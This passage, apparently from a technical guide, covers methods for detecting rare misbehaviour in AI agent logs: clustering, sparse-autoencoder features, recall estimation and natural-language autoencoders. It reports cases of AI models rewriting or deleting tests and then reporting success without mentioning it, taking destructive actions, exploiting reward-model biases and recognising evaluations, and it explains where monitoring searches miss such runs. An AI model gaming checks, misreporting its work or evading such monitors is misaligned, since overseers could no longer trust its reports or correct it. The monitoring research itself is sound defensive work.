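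A *nearest-neighbour outlier score* ranks runs by the distance to their $k$-th nearest neighbour, without forming groups. Runs with few similar runs come first. The value of $k$ determines which groups the score can detect. If the 20 runs lie close together, each is a short distance from its fifth neighbour and looks normal at $k = 5$. At $k = 20$, all 20 scores rise, because each run has only 19 others in its group and the 20th neighbour has to come from outside it.

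| Method | 20 similar runs, far from the rest | 20 runs scattered among ordinary ones | One run far from all others |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | Separate only if very far away or if there are many clusters | Absorbed | Usually absorbed |
| HDBSCAN | Separate if the size limit is 20 or less | Absorbed or marked as noise | Marked as noise |
| Distance to the $k$-th neighbour | High if $k$ is at least 20 | Ordinary | High for any $k$ |

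Nobody knows the size of an undiscovered group, so it makes sense to compute the outlier score for several values of $k$, such as 1, 5, 25 and 100, and read from the top of each list. If the 20 runs don't resemble each other after the task has been removed, as in the middle column, no method helps and the team needs better vectors.

### How principal components can discard a rare direction

Analysts often shorten the vectors before clustering with *principal component analysis* (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. This can remove the very difference that the search is meant to find. If a share $p$ of the runs is shifted by a distance $\delta$ in some direction, the shift adds a variance of

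$$p(1-p)\,\delta^2$$

along it. For 20 runs in 10,000 this is about $0.002\,\delta^2$, while a difference that divides the corpus in half adds $0.25\,\delta^2$. The rare group would have to be shifted 11 times as far to produce the same variance.

Suppose the team keeps 100 PCA components that account for 80% of the variance. The direction that separates the 20 runs could lie entirely in the other 20%, and adding it back would barely change the percentage, so high retained variance doesn't show that PCA kept that direction. The team can give rare features more weight before applying PCA, which makes it more likely to keep their directions. The team can also measure how much of each run's vector PCA discarded and read the runs that lost the most.

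### Groups of one that analysts set aside

An analyst may discard a rare run even after an algorithm isolates it. *Agent Mentor* (Ben-Gigi, Limonad and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that controls access to a protected resource. Its instructions were to "Reject users that are unauthorized and untrusted", which could mean users who are both or users who are either. The researchers asked the agent 100 times whether to admit Trudy, who was authorised but untrusted, and wanted it to refuse.

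The researchers excluded two incomplete runs. They embedded the final answers of the other 98 and applied k-means, adding clusters until another one made little difference. A language model named each cluster from a sample of up to three runs.

| Cluster name | Runs |
|---|---|
| Allow unless both unauthorized and untrusted | 58 |
| Apology and refusal | 37 |
| Apologetic Refusal | 1 |
| Refusal | 1 |
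| Prompting user to ask questions | 1 |

Ben-Gigi and colleagues considered the last three clusters negligible because each contained a single run. That was sensible, since they wanted to repair the ambiguous instruction. Two of the three runs also seem to be ordinary refusals in slightly different words. But in the third, the agent apparently invited the user to ask questions when it had just been asked one. A fault that occurs in one run in 98 is five times as common as test rewriting in the invented corpus, and would appear about 100 times in 10,000 runs. The two incomplete runs might have been worth reading too.

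Other projects have similar rules. Zhao and colleagues discarded every combination of model, task and harness with fewer than ten runs, and every run with fewer than five steps. These cutoffs make estimates of a model's typical behaviour more reliable, but they also remove runs that ended suspiciously early. An experimental part of Dar's system drops any category that makes up less than a set share of the steps. If the hypothetical team applied a 1% minimum to its runs, it would lose every group with fewer than 100 runs.

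A search for unusual runs should start with the smallest groups. Many will contain corrupted logs or unusual tasks, which a reviewer can usually recognise quickly. The reviewer can also read single-run groups together when their leading features are similar.

### Whole runs or single steps

One strange action may hardly change the vector of a 40,000-token run, so Dar clusters individual steps. Taxi computes a text embedding for each step, groups the embeddings with k-means, and has a language model name each group. Users can also define groups by text patterns, such as the wording of an error message.

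The report describes five problems that users found this way in real logs:

- A faulty search tool told agents that there were no matches when there were.
- Agents investigated things outside the scope that the user had set.
- Agents looked up the same unchanging fact again in every run.
- Agents kept trying to use a program that nobody had installed.
- An expired credential caused login failures in many unrelated runs.

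Many of the affected runs still completed their tasks, so their scores would not have revealed the problems. Plain k-means found most of the five problems. But these are the system developer's brief accounts of successes, and the problems recurred across many runs. They are good evidence that clustering steps can reveal unknown faults, but much weaker evidence that it can reveal faults that occur only 20 times.

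Clustering individual steps also groups them mainly by topic. In the code-scanning runs, k-means grouped steps by the subject of the code, such as database queries or redirects. To get groups based on behaviour, Dar wrote text patterns for what the agent said it was doing.

Clustering individual steps also makes the rare group a much smaller share of the data. If each run in the invented example has 100 steps, the 20 rewritten tests are 20 steps among a million. On large collections, Taxi computes the cluster centres from a sample and assigns every step to the nearest one. A 10% sample would contain about two of the 20 edits, too few to form a centre. A larger problem is that a single step on its own doesn't show whether a test edit was legitimate.

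A compromise is to replace each step with the name of its group and look for unusual sequences. Dar did this by estimating how often each kind of step follows another, then listing the runs with the least likely sequences. The list was full of unusual but harmless runs. The agents in them had mostly been reading test files, templates and configuration files, and most correctly concluded that the warning concerned code outside the product.

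The order of steps may matter less than expected for telling good runs from bad ones. Gill and colleagues compared classifiers that used only the kinds of steps in a run with classifiers that also used short sequences of steps. On most combinations of benchmark and model, adding the sequences made little difference or lowered the score, although in one case it raised the AUROC from 0.913 to 0.948. These classifiers predicted task success, which may depend less on order than test rewriting does.

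Units larger than a run, by contrast, hide rare behaviour. Ma and colleagues clustered their 126 combinations of model and harness by the medians of 16 behavioural measures, because a median over hundreds of runs is stable. That stability also means a few unusual runs barely change it. The median number of rewritten tests, for example, stays at zero unless the agent rewrites a test in at least half of its runs.

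### What is known about clustering by activations

Taxi and Agent Mentor both cluster text rather than activations. Taxi clusters steps and compares runs by the kinds of actions they contain, while Agent Mentor clusters final answers. Anthropic's monitoring used SAE features to flag transcripts, and Claude then grouped only the flagged ones.

The most direct evidence comes from Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They studied gpt-oss-20b, an open model, in a small maze drawn in text, where it had to collect a key and open a door. They clustered the activations of sentences in its reasoning, after reducing them to 100 principal components that kept 77.84% of the variance. They used k-means with 12 clusters, and also HDBSCAN, which marked 77.1% of the sentences as noise. The clusters matched labels of the sentences' meaning only weakly, scoring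 0.131 on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect match.

These results suggest that a density-based method may leave too many runs unclustered for an analyst to read. If HDBSCAN marked the same share of the invented runs as noise, the analyst would have about 7,700 to read. But the results come from single sentences in one small maze, which may behave differently from whole runs on a thousand tasks. They also rely on raw activations, which lack the labels that let an analyst remove irrelevant features.

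*CLUE* (2025) uses one activation summary per attempt, but for reasoning problems rather than agent tasks. It computes how the activations change over an attempt, averages these changes separately for known successes and known failures, and classifies a new attempt by which average is closer. Like the method of Gill and colleagues, it needs labels and separates two common groups. None of these experiments clusters whole agent runs by their activations to find a rare group, so it is unknown whether the 20 test-rewriting runs would end up in the same cluster.

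## Check what was found and estimate what was missed

A search like this will put some harmless runs on the team's list and leave some bad ones off. Suppose a feature labeled "weakening a test" fires in 60 runs in the invented corpus, including 15 of the 20 bad runs in which the agent rewrote a failing test. In the other 45, the agent was correcting a test that was out of date. The team can identify these 45 by reading the 60 runs on the list, but the five bad runs that aren't on it are much harder to find.

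### Five checks, from cheap to expensive

The quickest check is to read the passages where each feature fired most strongly. If the search stored them, a person can read all 60 in about an hour. The team should also read runs in which the feature doesn't fire, preferably other attempts at the same tasks, and mix the two kinds so that the reader doesn't know which is which. Otherwise the label may influence the reader's judgement. A plausible description isn't enough, since experts in the Diplomacy study approved of hypotheses that misled other people. A reader can judge whether the label fits the text, but can't tell from the text what causes the behaviour.

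The team can then write a text search based on what it has read. A rule that lists every run in which the agent edits a test file after a failure would find rewritten tests that the feature missed, along with many legitimate edits. It would miss an agent that used a script to disable the test. Because the rule doesn't depend on the reader model or the SAE, it gives independent evidence. A text search can also help find the cause. Anthropic searched the training data of Mythos Preview for phrases and commands from the model's misbehaviour, and traced some of the misbehaviour to data that had reinforced very similar behaviour.

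A more demanding check uses runs that played no part in the search. If the team sets aside half of the corpus beforehand, that half will contain about ten of the 20 runs, which leaves only the other ten for the search. If a feature fires in exactly the ten held-out runs and all ten passed, the one-sided p-value is about $0.7^{10} \approx 0.03$. That is good enough for one planned test, though far too weak for a search over 65,536 features. The two halves should contain different tasks, because a feature that only responds to a particular task will pass the check if that task appears in both. Even then, the check can't detect a bias that affects the whole corpus, such as a harness that cuts off its logs.

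Repeating the search with another dictionary or layer usually means processing the whole corpus again. The team should check whether the repeat finds the same runs, even if the top feature differs. In the GPT-2 audit, Moghadasi and Ghaderi found the same troublesome word in five sets of prompts, but the same top feature in only one. A negative result at another layer is weak evidence against a finding. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a tool to describe a model's activations in words. Its descriptions revealed the model's hidden motive at a layer just before the middle, but not at one two-thirds of the way through.

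The most demanding check is to change the feature's value while the agent works and see whether its behaviour changes. The team needs the agent's weights and an SAE for that model, and must generate many continuations from just before the action. The results can be hard to interpret. When Anthropic amplified the feature for unsafe code, Mythos Preview often refused to continue searching for credentials. Suppressing the feature also made the searching less common, but the model then approached the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour and stronger amplification reduced it. The team should therefore try several strengths in both directions and use random vectors as a control.

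A finding is more convincing when both intervention and observation support it. Anthropic found that adding vectors for calm emotions, such as "peaceful", made an early version of Mythos Preview deliberate less and take more destructive actions. In unaltered runs, vectors for positive emotions were also more active before destructive actions than before harmless alternatives. But such evidence doesn't show how many runs the search missed.

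### Precision, recall and the runs nobody has read

*Precision* is the share of runs on the list that show the behaviour. *Recall* is the share of runs with the behaviour that are on the list. For the feature in the example,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{15}{60} = 25\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{15}{20} = 75\%.$$

A precision of 25% is 125 times the rate in the whole corpus, and the team can measure it exactly by reading the 60 runs. The team can't calculate recall, because it doesn't know that there are 20 runs to find.

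Reading a random sample of the other 9,940 runs helps only a little. If a share $r$ of them contain a rewritten test, the chance that $n$ random readings find none is about $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on $r$ with 95% confidence:

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Suppose the team reads 300 of these runs and finds no cases. If the full set of these runs contains five cases, the chance of this happening is 86%. The limit is then 1%, or about 99 runs. If the team had missed that many, recall would be 15 / (15 + 99), or 13%. To lower the limit to 20 missed runs, the team would have to read about 1,400 without finding a case, and recall could still be as low as 43%. The rule also assumes that the reader recognises every case.

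*Planted runs* are a more efficient way to estimate recall. Someone who isn't running the search adds runs known to contain the behaviour, and the team counts how many its usual process finds. If it finds 8 of 10, the estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 97%. The team would have only a 2.5% chance of finding eight or more if the true recall were 44%, and the same chance of finding eight or fewer if it were 97%. Since the search found 15 real cases, the corpus probably contains between 15 and 34. Finding 80 of 100 planted runs would narrow the recall interval to about 71–87%.

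The planted runs have to resemble real ones in task, length and style. Telling an agent to cheat is the easiest way to make planted runs, but the instruction may affect how it writes, and the search could find the runs for that reason. It is better to give the agent tasks with a test that no honest solution can pass, and keep the runs in which it rewrites the test. The planted runs should also go through the whole process, including the human review, because a reviewer may dismiss a run that was flagged correctly. A team could plant several kinds of behaviour to see how much recall varies, but it still wouldn't know the recall for kinds that nobody thought to plant.

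The text search gives another rough estimate. If it finds 12 rewritten tests, nine of which the feature also found, the feature's recall is about 9/12, and the total is about 15 × 12/9 = 20. This assumes that the two methods miss runs independently. But both tend to find the obvious cases, which makes the recall estimate too high and the estimated total too low.

No published study appears to have measured the recall of a feature search for rare behaviour in long agent runs. The planted-text test by Jiang and colleagues comes close, but it measured whether their method recovered a planted link, not what share of the planted texts it found. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does measure recall, for game-playing agents. It selects the features that reach a set precision for a known concept, then calculates the share of decisions involving that concept on which at least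 one of those features fires. The same calculation would work for agent runs, but it requires labelled examples.

### Concepts that the dictionary misses

A well-labelled feature can still miss many examples of its concept. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested this on a sample from a dictionary of about a million features. For each feature, a language model read 15 passages on which the feature fired and wrote ten similar ones. Of 1,347 features with clear meanings, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. The new passages seem to have been good examples. People rated 62 that had failed to activate their feature and judged 79% indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for real examples.

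Most features did well on this test, but it excluded any feature with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and a search for rare behaviour depends on features like those. Tian and colleagues also found that larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity. Feature absorption may be part of the reason. A larger dictionary is more likely to have a feature for weakening a test, but that feature may fire in fewer of the 20 runs. Counting a run when any of several related features fires would recover some of the missed runs but also produce more false leads.

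A dictionary can also lack the concept. In a case much like the invented one, Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and later reported success without mentioning the deletion. A feature for knowingly breaking rules fired during the deletion. Descriptions of the model's activations also referred to a grader on about 10% of tokens, but Anthropic found no sign of this in the SAE features. Anthropic suspects the dictionary was too small to have learned the concept, although it probably had more than 2.5 million features.

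Publishers can also add blind spots. For example, about 6% of features have no label in the release that Jiang and colleagues used. If the values of unlabeled features are still available, the team can have a language model write labels for them from passages in its own corpus.

If the team uses the agent's own activations, the features may also change as the agent trains. Anthropic found that the effects of single features on Mythos Preview's behaviour often changed during the later stages of training. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), the accuracy of probes on small models fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. The information was still in the activations, and a linear correction fitted on pairs of activations from before and after those steps restored the probes' accuracy. If the team instead trains a new SAE at each checkpoint, a feature may split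 into several, so a drop in its count wouldn't mean that the behaviour had become rarer. The team can avoid both problems by using a fixed reader model.

### Checking features against descriptions in words

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) has no fixed dictionary. It works somewhat like an SAE, but with a text in the middle instead of a list of features. One language model, the verbaliser $V$, turns an activation $\mathbf{h}$ into a short text, and another, the reconstructor $R$, tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training makes

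$$\lVert \mathbf{h} - R(V(\mathbf{h})) \rVert^2$$

small on average. The versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied recovered 60–80% of the variance of the activations.

Such descriptions can cover concepts that a dictionary has no features for. The model with the hidden motive was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases of reward models, which score a model's answers in training. One of these biases was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate the model with different tools. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting reward models, and it didn't reliably help the agent identify the motive. The NLA did help, even without access to the training data. The comparison somewhat favors the NLA, because it began as a copy of the model under investigation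 and so already contained some information about the fictional study that described the biases.

Nobody can observe directly what a model believes, so the researchers tested the descriptions indirectly. They looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 thought it was being evaluated, and changed the conditions in three ways that should affect this belief:

- **Tests or ordinary use.** They took descriptions at 50 random tokens per transcript and counted the transcript if any of them mentioned an evaluation. This happened in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. It happened in 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of which were about designing evaluations.
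- **Steering.** Adding a vector for awareness of evaluation increased the mentions on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it reduced them.
- **Realism.** Rewriting the prompts to look more like real requests lowered the rate or left it the same on all 11 evaluations, although some of the differences were within the noise.

These results support comparing rates between conditions, but they don't show that a given rate is accurate. In one test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the descriptions revealed awareness less often than the model's own text did. The 50 sampled tokens apparently didn't include the short passages where the model mentioned the test. A feature search that sampled tokens the same way could miss such passages too.

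Internal measures don't always agree. Anthropic compared descriptions of Mythos Preview's activations with a probe for evaluation awareness, built from pairs of prompts in which one mentioned a test and the other didn't. The two measures were only weakly correlated, and Anthropic considers the probe somewhat noisy. Some transcripts stood out on both, which gave the researchers more confidence in those cases. When the measures disagree, researchers need other evidence to tell which one is wrong.

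In 465 transcripts of ordinary coding work, seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%, showed awareness in the descriptions. In simulated safety audits, 7.6% of turns showed awareness in the descriptions, the model's own text or both. The difference is in the expected direction, but even a low rate per turn adds up over a long run. If each invented run had 100 turns and each turn independently showed awareness at the lower rate, 23% of the runs would have at least one such turn.

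Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong overall agreement between descriptions and SAE features, but the descriptions are often more specific than any feature could confirm. In one case, a tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. An analysis of how features influenced the answer supported this by showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the question.

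The descriptions also contain many false statements. For example, a description of a text about Korean history named a source the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more often correct than claims about details, and claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more often correct than isolated ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to repeated claims.

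A description can be false even when the activation can be accurately reconstructed from it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the text has enough information to identify the activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, although simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

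Dingeto tested individual claims by changing each one to a false alternative and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. For a published NLA, the reconstruction got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The share of claims that affect the reconstruction is probably higher, because the test often misses them, and the remaining claims aren't necessarily false. Still, a good overall score isn't a reason to trust a particular detail. Dingeto also found that in small artificial settings the two models developed private codes, in which the reconstructor relied on false wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their larger NLAs, where paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected the reconstruction.

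*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) provides further evidence that reconstruction can improve while descriptions become less useful. As NLAs for the open model Qwen3-8B were trained, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing how the model had solved maths problems and when a text was written. A short final phase of training that rewarded true claims made the descriptions more accurate, whereas penalising false claims throughout training made them vague.

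They also tested whether descriptions add anything to the text. Qwen3-8B was usually better at judging a writer's age group, a writer's native language or a book's period from the descriptions than from the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. The descriptions were less useful for explaining behaviour. When Qwen gave a wrong answer after a misleading hint, better training methods didn't make it easier to tell from the descriptions whether the hint had caused the error. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that the activations contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. They cite a study in which NLAs were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

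Another limit is the number of tokens an NLA generates. It writes about 500 for each activation, so describing every agent-written token in the invented corpus would take 200 billion. Averaging activations over a window reduces this number, and can help reveal behaviour that takes up a whole passage. In one of Bazzani and Mossing's tests, Qwen made up information because a tool was broken. Wider windows revealed this more often, until they extended beyond the made-up passage. For shorter events, the team can use the features to choose which tokens to describe. Describing ten neighbouring tokens around the strongest firing in each of the 60 runs takes only about 300,000 tokens and shows which claims recur.
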